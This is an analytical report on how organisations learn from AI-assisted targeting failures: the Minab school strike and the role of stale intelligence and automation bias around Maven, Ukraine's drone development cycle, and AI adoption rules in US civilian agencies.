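The war had just begun, and the school was sending its pupils home when it was struck. Many of the parents whose accounts Airwars (2026) collected said the strike came within 30 minutes of the school first telling them it was closing. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class, said the first missile hit at about 11.16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis, puts the strike between 10.00 and 10.45. It counts three missiles, as did a spokesperson for Iran's education ministry.

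The interval between the missiles determines whether anyone could have stopped the later ones. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved pupils into the prayer room and telephoned their parents, and that the next missile hit that area. This account suggests a gap of several minutes. If Zakeri's timing is right, American officers had almost no time to look at the damage from the first missile. Launch records should show how long the interval was.

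Iranian authorities initially told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Later counts are lower and agree more closely with each other.

| Source of the count | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, by 11 March | At least 175 | No figure |
| Iranian state media, early reports | 168 | No figure |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
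| Airwars, 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's list also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Airwars does not accept a government's list until it finds independent sources for the names. It first confirmed 152 deaths and later raised its minimum to 157. Iran's revised figure is more credible because the government had no obvious motive to lower its own count. Boys studied on the ground floor of Shajarah Tayyebeh and girls upstairs, though many news reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

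### How the school stayed on a target list

The school building was originally part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of CENTCOM, told a House committee that the school was on an "active" cruise missile base (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026). An Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) partly supports this, since it found that the school and the base shared an outer wall, but it also confirmed that a fence separated them. The school was not a lawful target, even though the base next to it was.

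Reporting on the inquiry describes a series of missed chances to discover the change:

1. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's main database of foreign facilities, kept the old label after the building became a school.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a tool that had no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.
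3. The DIA did not correct the record in the years that followed, although its rules require staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years.
4. Senior officers received warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". They put the targets on the strike list anyway, according to a CNN report summarised in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* (2026).
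5. CENTCOM officers drew up coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data without checking it against current pictures.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes a Sky documentary interview with a former DIA target analyst, who is the source for the revalidation rule. The analyst said colleagues routinely warned their superiors about neglected records, but the agency's leaders considered the existing level of maintenance acceptable. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA. The New York Times (2026) adds that Iran's navy, which owned the Minab base, had not been a top priority for the DIA.

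The reported warnings concerned Iranian targets in general, so commanders may have known their data was old without knowing about the school. Three sources told CNN that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Several people, including military lawyers, had to approve the target, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label could not have revealed the error. Three reviewers who each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in 1,000 if they consulted different evidence. If they all read the same record, they can all miss the same error, and a fourth reviewer would hardly help.

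The military had made a similar mistake before. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map.

### Whether AI was to blame

The first accounts mostly cleared AI. The preliminary finding in March was that outdated data had led to the strike. Investigators had considered whether an AI model or another data program was at fault, but officials thought this unlikely. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who held people responsible. They said the school was a fixed target that planners had chosen in advance and people had reviewed, so image-recognition software wasn't needed to find it.

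Bloomberg published a fuller account on 19 September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. According to Erfan's (2026) summary of that account, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings by mentioning only AI.

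The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

These accounts are compatible. In March the main suspicion was that software had mistaken a school for a base, and nothing reported since supports that. In the September account, people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, and they assumed the record was sound when Maven showed no warning. Testing the software's accuracy would not detect this form of automation bias, because it can happen without Maven producing a wrong output. The DIA maintained the data, CENTCOM planned the strike and Palantir supplied the platform, and each could assume that someone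 else was checking for stale records.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned the faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and left people fewer opportunities to verify it, even if AI did not create that intelligence. Just Security suggests that software may have "laundered" the old error by making it look like confident analysis.

Planners made the mistake in the Belgrade bombing without AI, which is evidence against giving AI too much of the blame for the school strike. How much it deserves depends mainly on whether CENTCOM's staff would have examined recent pictures of the school without Maven. According to Erfan's summary, they relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours, which suggests that the software displaced a real check. But staff cuts and the pace of the first day might have eliminated that check anyway.

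The argument is stronger when applied to the whole campaign. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours. If one record in 500 had been as outdated as the one for Minab, those strikes would have hit about ten wrongly labelled sites. Planners without AI might have made errors at the same rate, but they could not have struck so many targets before anyone had time to reconsider the data.

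Pentagon officials say that commanders, not Maven, decide whether to strike, and this appears to have been the case at Minab. That did not protect the school, because the commanders had the same incorrect record as Maven.

The sources for all these accounts may have had their own interests, such as protecting commanders by blaming software or protecting Maven by blaming people. The full inquiry would help outsiders judge between these accounts.

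### The UN mission's findings

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and thought the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

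According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission found that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. This is consistent with the preliminary American finding that officers aimed at the building on purpose while wrongly believing it was a barracks. The mission called the crime "launching an indiscriminate attack", which is different from deliberately attacking people known to be civilians.

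Just Security, whose analysis relied on the preliminary finding, doubted that the strike amounted to a war crime, because international criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge. It considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because that requires only negligence. It also thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the error. The warnings CNN later reported weaken the commanders' defence, although they may have been too general to defeat it.

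Whether officers were careless or reckless also affects what the military needs to correct. Better procedures can help officers who did not know their data was old. If officers knew and went ahead, somebody outside the chain of command needs the power to stop them.

### The civilian protection programme and its end

In 2022 Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defence, launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme to prevent such mistakes, after failures that included the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that it called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and a detailed analysis of the risks before an attack. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence employed people with experience of choosing targets, including Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist. Human Rights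 Watch says American forces have improved in several ways in recent years, such as by using multiple intelligence sources and having teams advise commanders on the civilian environment.

The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, when Hegseth was making "lethality" a top priority. Cooper told the Senate in May 2026 that CENTCOM's civilian casualty team had shrunk from ten officers to one within a year. According to the Miami Herald's *A Top U.S. Commander Dismisses Reports of Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), he said that most of the others had moved to new positions in the command and still helped prevent civilian deaths. Military officials told the reporters that a skeleton staff at the Pentagon had taken over some of the team's investigations.

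Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Some had worked on the programme and may overrate it, and their claim is not specifically about Minab. The DIA's record also stayed wrong throughout the programme's three years. But a team mapping civilian life would have used evidence from outside the DIA's database, and the school had an online presence, painted walls and a playground.

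The cut in staff could have made examining targets much slower. As an illustration, if each target took an hour, ten people working 40 hours a week could get through a list of 1,000 in two and a half weeks, while one person would need almost six months. A planner who wanted every target on the first day's list examined would have had to start much earlier with the smaller team.

The Pentagon had therefore learned from earlier failures and then discarded much of what it had built. The civilian protection staff mostly advised, unlike the Navy officials who can refuse to certify a submarine. Ending their programme did not stop any operation, and the harm became visible only when something went wrong.

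At the Senate hearing, Senator Mark Kelly asked Cooper whether he would bring back some of the officers if the inquiry found an error in the targeting process. Cooper called the question "a hypothetical" and said he would wait for the investigation.

### Noticing and explaining

The table dates the main steps from the first warning onwards.

| Date | Step | Days after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An analyst records that the site has changed | About seven years before |
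| 28 February 2026 | The strike | 0 |
| 11 March | The press reports the preliminary finding | 11 |
| April | The investigating officer submits a first version of the inquiry | 32–61 |
| 26 May | Cooper sends a memo on protecting civilians | 87 |
| 22 September | The press describes changes to Maven and to targeting procedures | 206 |
| 15 October | The press reports that the inquiry will stay secret until after the midterm elections | 229 |

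According to CCTV's summary, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. President Trump still blamed Iran in March, although Iran has no Tomahawk missiles.

The American military did much worse with less famous incidents. On 14 May, Cooper told the Senate that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, and admitted that his staff had not investigated any of the incidents documented by The New York Times or human rights groups. The newspaper had verified damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, and Airwars had recorded at least 300 incidents that harmed civilians. Israel was also bombing Iran, so American strikes probably did not cause all of this harm. But Pentagon policy requires an initial review of every reported casualty to establish whether American forces were active in the area.

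Five days later, Cooper told the House that he and his staff had spent the weekend reviewing all 39 damaged sites and that only Minab "correlated" with an American strike. He said the other 38 did not involve American munitions. He may be right, but two days is a short time to rule out 38 incidents, and the command's records about buildings had already proved wrong at Minab.

The Pentagon also seems to have explained the failure fairly quickly, at least in private. It opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and assigned it to a general officer from outside CENTCOM, which offered some independence. But lawmakers said CENTCOM had withheld the officer's report since receiving a first version in April, according to Egypt Independent (2026). Cooper promised in May to publish an unclassified version,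 and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes lawmakers demanding the findings two months later.

A separate review of the intelligence behind the strike had also stalled by July, though such reviews are normally routine. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* calls it delayed, while Crust News says nobody had ordered it. An official told CNN that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation" and kept others from looking into the strike. Without that review, the DIA will have a harder time finding out why its staff left the record unchanged.

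DIA staff also had reason to fear blame. Egypt Independent reports that Hegseth and the White House became upset with the agency's leaders after one of its analyses undermined Trump's descriptions of how effective a military operation had been. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. An analyst who saw this might hesitate to write an assessment that embarrasses the government.

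In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the inquiry until after the elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who thought the administration wanted to avoid reminding voters of the strike. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published the inquiry.

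### Correcting the software and the procedures

In a memo of 26 May, Cooper told everyone in the command that the duty to protect civilians applied to "every target nomination" and every strike. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the memo a "general reminder to the force". The passages the article quotes restate the law of war and contain no rule about the age of intelligence. An officer who believed that the school was a barracks could have followed them and still approved the strike.

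More concrete changes came to light in September. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes three kinds:

- CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use.
- Analysts receive more open-source intelligence, meaning publicly available information, about civilian activity around a target.
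- Staff follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

These changes address several of the errors at Minab. Maven can now do more of what some staff wrongly thought it was already doing. Open sources would probably have revealed the school, and a stricter refresh should catch a site that nobody has looked at for years. Relying more on software is reasonable even though staff had relied on it too much, because a program can compare thousands of records with maps and recent pictures, which a small staff cannot.

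But an automated check may make people less careful about the targets it does not flag. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings, and that the software flags nine of them and 50 others by mistake. Analysts then have 59 targets to examine closely instead of 1,000. One civilian building remains among the 941 unflagged targets, and a reviewer who trusts the new check has less reason to look for it. CENTCOM could measure this risk by inserting known schools and clinics into practice lists and counting how many the software and the reviewers both miss. The Yeshiva World's account gives no error rates for the new functions.

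Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who sees a warning may remove a school from one strike list but leave the wrong label in place for the next planner. In 2019, a correct observation similarly stayed in a system that did not update the main record. The DIA has been developing a replacement for the database, but the project is behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, an agency spokesperson said only, in general terms, that its analysts do thorough work.

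Keeping the records current would take a large but not impossible effort. The former DIA analyst spoke of hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If there were 200,000 and each needed an hour's review every five years, the work would take about 20 full-time staff. If each review took half a day, it would take about 80. Covering other countries would require more staff, but the agency could start with buildings close to homes and with targets in current war plans.

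The reported changes are mostly what Argyris called single-loop learning. They improve the search for wrong records but don't address whether commanders should strike thousands of targets in a few days when many of the records are old, or whether the civilian protection staff should return.

### How far the correction has spread, and how long it took

A Maven update can reach every American command quickly, but The Yeshiva World attributes the procedural changes to CENTCOM and does not mention other commands. Planners in the Pacific and Europe also depend on DIA records and could have the same problem with a different building. The Pentagon can share the inquiry with them in secret, but NATO, which also uses Maven, may not receive it. Researchers outside government cannot check whether the changes address the causes of the strike.

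Measured from the strike to the report of the new procedures, the learning lag was 206 days, or almost seven months. The changes may have begun earlier, since the press reports do not date them individually. But any correction that took more than 38 days came too late for the main campaign.

The lag has lasted about seven years since the first known warning, the analyst's note in 2019, and it continues because the military has not fixed how corrections reach the main database. Linking the analyst's tool to that database in 2019 might have prevented the strike without any advance in AI.

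In March, CENTCOM could have suspended strikes on fixed sites until someone had checked each site against a recent image, just as the Navy imposed a temporary restriction after the Thresher sank. The preliminary finding gave CENTCOM enough information to do this within 11 days, when almost four weeks of the campaign remained. CENTCOM has not publicly announced any such restriction.

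## Ukraine's fast cycle of drone development

Ukraine's drone war is the best evidence that an armed force can fix problems with its technology about as fast as it fields it. When Russian jammers began cutting the radio link between drones and their pilots, Ukrainian firms added small computers that steer the drones through the last seconds of an attack. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, reports that such guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

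Ukraine develops drones quickly because Russia has more soldiers and resources. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI was "about our survival".

### From a failed attack to a new version

A typical cycle has five steps:

1. A crew watches its attack on video. Footage from the front feeds Delta, the military's system for sharing a live picture of the battlefield.
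2. The unit tells the manufacturer what went wrong. Units manage their own budgets and can negotiate contracts directly, according to the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, so a firm that ignores complaints can lose the customer.
3. The manufacturer changes the hardware or retrains the software, and a unit tries the new version, often in combat.
4. Other units order it through Brave1 Market, an online shop run by Brave1, the government's defence technology agency.
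5. Russian forces find a way to jam, deceive or copy it, and the cycle starts again.

Some units do part of the manufacturer's work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) visited a battalion with its own workshop, where soldiers program drones and test new features on a simulator. Developers told the 7th Rapid Response Corps that they had worked directly with its brigades since late 2022 or early 2023.

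Under a points scheme, a unit submits at least two videos of each hit, and Brave1 checks them and awards points that the unit can spend on more equipment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The scheme grew from 95 drone units in August 2025 to 400 by November, according to DroneXL. Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports that about 95% of drone units have now joined.

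The government changes the rewards as its priorities change. By August 2025 a tank was worth only eight points and an enemy drone pilot 25, The Philadelphia Inquirer found. The next month officials doubled the reward for hitting infantry, and capturing a soldier now earns ten times as much as killing one, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*.

The defence ministry also uses battlefield data to decide what to buy. Odessa Journal's *A new type of FPV drone has been tested in Ukraine* reports that 80% of resources go to products the data shows to be effective and 20% to new technology. Without the 20%, new designs would struggle to get a combat record.

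Developers can use some of the same data to train their models. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes Avengers Labs, a training platform with five million labelled frames of battlefield video, mostly from Delta. More than 100 companies use a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which focuses on aerial targets. Without such platforms, each firm would have to collect its own footage and might know only about the faults its own customers had encountered.

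### How long the steps take

Brave1 and CSIS's interviews provide times for several parts of the cycle. The delivery figures come from an August 2025 report by UNITED24 Media.

| Step | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a video of a hit to commanders | Immediate | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Delivering equipment ordered with points | 10 days on average, 5 at best | UNITED24 Media |
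| Fitting one firm's targeting kit to a new type of drone | Several weeks to a month | CSIS |
| Teaching an operator to use autonomous functions | 30 minutes to a day | CSIS |
| Copying an enemy's hardware | Weeks | CSIS |

The ten-day average is probably too low. It covers only orders that had already arrived, about a quarter of that month's orders by value, and leaves out the slower ones that were still on their way.

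None of these figures covers the whole cycle from the first failure to a fix in general use. Fitting a kit and delivering the drones would together take roughly five or six weeks, and diagnosing the fault and designing a fix would take more time. A software update for drones that already carry the kit could be much quicker. Even a three-month cycle would be less than half the 206 days between the Minab school strike and the first reports of new American procedures.

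Ukraine also has an unusual advantage in spreading corrections because it uses up its drones so fast. The Australian Army Research Centre puts consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month. If units hold a month's supply, an improved model will replace the old one about a month after deliveries switch to it, without recalls or repairs. The US Navy, by contrast, had to examine submarines it expected to keep for decades.

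### Steering a drone after jamming cuts the link

The most common attack drones are small quadcopters that a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. Many Russian vehicles and positions have a portable jammer that blocks radio signals within about 200–300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported in November 2024 that jamming had cut hit rates to 30–50%, and to as low as 10% for new pilots.

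Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile guidance, takes over before the drone reaches a jammer. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on to it with a switch. After that, the drone needs no radio signal, because one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another controls the motors. In a version from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, a separate neural network keeps updating the target's outline as it moves.

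A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. A truck travelling at 50 km/h moves about 150 metres in that time, so the guidance has to correct the drone's course continuously. If the pilot notices during those 11 seconds that the truck is an ambulance, the jammer will block any order to turn away.

The reported improvement from guidance depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap drones typically succeeded 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeeded 30–50% of the time. Guidance that hits 75% of the time would raise a typical crew's success rate about sixfold but would not quite double the rate of a pilot who already hit 40%. These figures are estimates from interviews, and crews may have used guided drones on easier or harder targets than unguided ones.

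Even so, the economic case is strong. The Fourth Law's module costs $50–100. If a $500 drone hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. Adding a $75 module and raising the hit rate to 75% would reduce that to about $770. The army also needs fewer experienced pilots, who take much longer to train.

CSIS lists fog, snow, decoys, camouflage and dense cities as conditions in which guidance fails. The drone may also hit a tank without striking a weak point, disabling it instead of destroying it. A pilot whose unit had tried such systems told Euromaidan Press that they were "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. The Institute for the Study of War noted in June 2025 that people still had to retrain the models for new or complex environments.

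The technology has since spread. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use began on small attack drones in 2025 and on larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. By August 2026 units were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems, and the defence ministry wants such software on every drone at the front. The ministry says that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since January, but gives no starting number or hit rate.

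Ukraine's Ministry of Defence ran its first large test of this technology under a single set of rules in September 2026. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a manufacturer had to hit the target in at least two of three attempts, and six of the seven did.

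If each system's true hit rate were 75%, about 84% of them would pass, or roughly six in seven, so the result fits CSIS's estimate. But three attempts reveal little about any single product, since one that hit only half the time would have an even chance of a recommendation. Dozens of systems were also already in combat before the test. Fielding them first is defensible for a country under attack, especially if the older drones miss far more often, but it means that soldiers had already done much of the comparison in combat.

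### Russia learns too

Ukraine's gains are temporary because Russia has its own cycle of drone development. "The Russians learn fast," a member of the battalion with the workshop told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2025, adding that they were beginning to use AI to manoeuvre their drones. CSIS found that either side can copy hardware within weeks. Ukrainian firms encrypt their software, and one widely used targeting system requires a PIN before each mission, so a captured drone reveals less.

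Russia also solved the jamming problem without AI, by building large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot block a signal inside a cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that this had worked better than Ukraine's approach at the time. Ukraine adopted cable drones as well. A fast development cycle helps only if a force will drop its favoured technology when the other side's works better.

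By 2026 Russia was also using AI to choose targets. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, and an analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had selected the target itself, according to LB.ua.

Because advantages are temporary, spreading new technology slowly wastes much of its value. Suppose a new guidance method works for six months before Russia counters it. If it takes two months to reach every unit, they all have it for four months while it is still effective, but if it takes five, they have it for only one. Russian countermeasures may also mean that the 70–80% success rate CSIS published in March 2025 no longer holds, even though the software has improved.

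### What a video of a hit leaves out

Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and the President of Ukraine's office says the military recorded every strike. Ukraine used 200,000 drones a month, or about 2.4 million that year, so roughly two-thirds of them had no recorded hit. Some were reconnaissance drones, and crews may have sent several at one target. But many must have crashed, lost their signal or missed, and a points scheme based on hits gives units little reason to document those flights.

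Data that leave out misses can favour the wrong product. If one drone hits 2,000 targets in 10,000 flights and another hits 400 in 1,000, the first has five times as many hits but half the success rate. Brave1 could correct for this by comparing hits with the number of drones it delivered, as long as it knows how many are still in storage.

Ukrainian forces cause some drone failures themselves. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. A crew that loses its video feed may not know whose jammer caused the loss. Better guidance software can hide this problem by making drones less dependent on their link to the crew, but the units still fail to coordinate.

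Misidentifications are the hardest failures to count. A video can show that a drone hit a man without showing who he was, and a unit that realises it killed a civilian or one of its own soldiers has nothing to gain from submitting the recording. Reviewers may catch some errors in the videos they receive, but the rest are missing from the data that the ministry uses to reward units and choose equipment.

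Outside monitors can't fill the gap. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the September test as an incident or hazard. The database can record a test that a ministry announces, but not a mistaken strike that nobody reports. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainians could examine the wreckage because the drone had fallen on their side. When a Ukrainian drone hits the wrong person in occupied territory, Russia has the wreckage, and Ukraine has good reason to distrust what Russia says about it.

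The defence ministry maintains that a person always makes the decision to strike. This is easiest to accept when a pilot has chosen a particular vehicle on the screen, and less clearly true of the Hornet, a longer-range drone. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet can select its own target inside Russian-held territory, even without a connection. A person may still choose the area and type of target before launch, but cannot then assess the individual truck before the strike.

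Software can also weaken the pilot's check on targets while the link is still working. Radio Svoboda (2026) quotes a user who praised AI for spotting a target a kilometre away that the person flying might not see. A pilot who cannot make out the target has only the software's label to rely on, which makes automation bias more likely.

Ukrainian specialists know about these dangers. Tsvok said in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) that machines make mistakes, as people do, and that an automatic gun turret should work alone only where its owners are certain no friendly troops are present. Where there may be civilians, he said, someone has to manage that risk. He also said his centre was still working out how to measure what AI contributes. He named enemy casualties, the speed and accuracy of attacks, and Ukraine's own losses as measures, but not civilian harm.

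A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is limited because a drone pilot, unlike the planners at Minab, usually sees the target live, but in both cases an accurate hit on the wrong people can be mistaken for a success. Ukrainians were familiar with this danger after more than four years of daily combat, but there was no public count of how often it occurred.

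This matters less on a stretch of front that civilians have left than it does far behind the front, where AI-guided drones are now striking. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) describes attacks more than 50 km beyond the front line, and a brigade has filmed a Hornet drone over occupied Mariupol.

The government could use its points scheme to encourage crews to report failures. The scheme already rewards more than destruction, since a capture earns ten times as many points as a kill. The government could also give crews points for carefully documenting a miss, a case of friendly jamming or a mistaken identification, and promise not to punish them for honest reports.

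### What other armed forces could copy

Deborah Fairlamb, an American investor in Kyiv, told The War Zone that the West was not learning from Ukraine's speed. She funds companies that would benefit if it did, but much of what she admires is possible in peacetime. Any government could give units their own budgets, let them talk directly to manufacturers, and build a shared library of labelled footage. It could also test competing products on the same task, as Ukraine did in September.

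A peacetime force could keep better records than Ukraine does. On a test range, staff can log every flight, recover the wreckage and place dummy civilians among the targets. They can then measure how often a system attacks the wrong target, which almost nobody can do at the front.

Ukraine's volume of use is harder to reproduce. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights would appear about 200 times a month at Ukraine's rate of use. An army that flies 500 drones a month would see it about once every two months and might dismiss it as bad luck.

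A test range also lacks an enemy who changes methods every few weeks. The American firm Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once before flying it over contested territory in 2024. Other armies could stage similar trials with the jammers they know about, but they would learn of new ones later than the units that face them.

Foreign manufacturers can partly make up for this by going to Ukraine. Russian jamming defeated an older drone from the American firm Skydio, along with several other American models. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while they developed a better drone. That is roughly one visit a month, whereas a Ukrainian workshop can hear from its users every day.

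Ukraine also accepts risks that would be unreasonable elsewhere. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukrainians were "more open to testing and trying anything" than cautious Western bureaucracies. A soldier under assault whose drones hit 15% of the time gains a great deal from a new model that hits 50%, even if nobody has tested it properly. An army at peace can spend two more months on tests without losing territory, and its own soldiers and neighbours would suffer most from a drone that failed in training.

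The method also suits cheap drones better than cruise missiles. When a drone misses, its crew usually loses one drone and can launch another within minutes. Cruise missiles are too expensive and destructive to test by firing thousands and seeing what they hit, so their users have to find most of the mistakes before launch.

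## AI in American civilian agencies

US civilian agencies are also adopting AI quickly, although no enemy is forcing them to. About 40 of them disclosed some 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Its total rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects it had previously left out.

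American civilian agencies answer to the same president as the Pentagon, buy from many of the same suppliers and face the same congressional auditors. But they have to publish lists of the AI they use, and they are not at war. Comparing them with the Pentagon helps to separate the effects of secrecy and war from problems that any large organisation would have when adopting AI quickly.

### Pressure without an enemy

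Some of the pressure comes from the president. In January 2025 Trump signed an order to advance America's "global AI dominance". In April the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) ties civilian purchases to "American AI leadership" and national security. An agency that processes benefit claims therefore hears much the same argument about rivalry as the armed forces do, although two more months of testing there would do little to help China.

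In a White House (2025) announcement, federal technology official Greg Barbaccia blamed a "widening gap" in adoption on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. He had a point, since leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. Delay also harms veterans waiting for a decision on their benefits.

Staff cuts add to the pressure and make mistakes harder to catch. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, who said at an event that his agency no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous network monitoring. These controls may limit the damage from a security breach, but they would not catch a wrong answer. An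 official from Customs and Border Protection (CBP) at the same event still favoured human checks.

Agencies may also have lost some of their AI specialists in the cuts of early 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that many had joined less than a year earlier, and that recent recruits are easier to dismiss. Nobody has published how many left.

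Suppliers and the government's central purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), have made buying AI easier. In August 2025 GSA reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which let an agency order a chatbot without negotiating its own contract. On GSA's own AI platform, USAi, officials are seeking to pay by usage, which is cheaper than buying licences for staff who rarely use it. Low prices make it easier to start using a tool, but agencies still have to pay people to check it. At a conference covered by FedScoop, an official from the Office of Management and Budget said that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had given at least one big chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

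### The rules and who is exempt

OMB issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and to identify the "high-impact" ones. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health, safety or access to services. OMB lists 15 categories that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, eligibility for benefits and the screening of job applicants. An agency can decide that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact, but an official has to give written reasons.

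For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deploying it.
2. Write an impact assessment, and have someone who did not help develop the system review it.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
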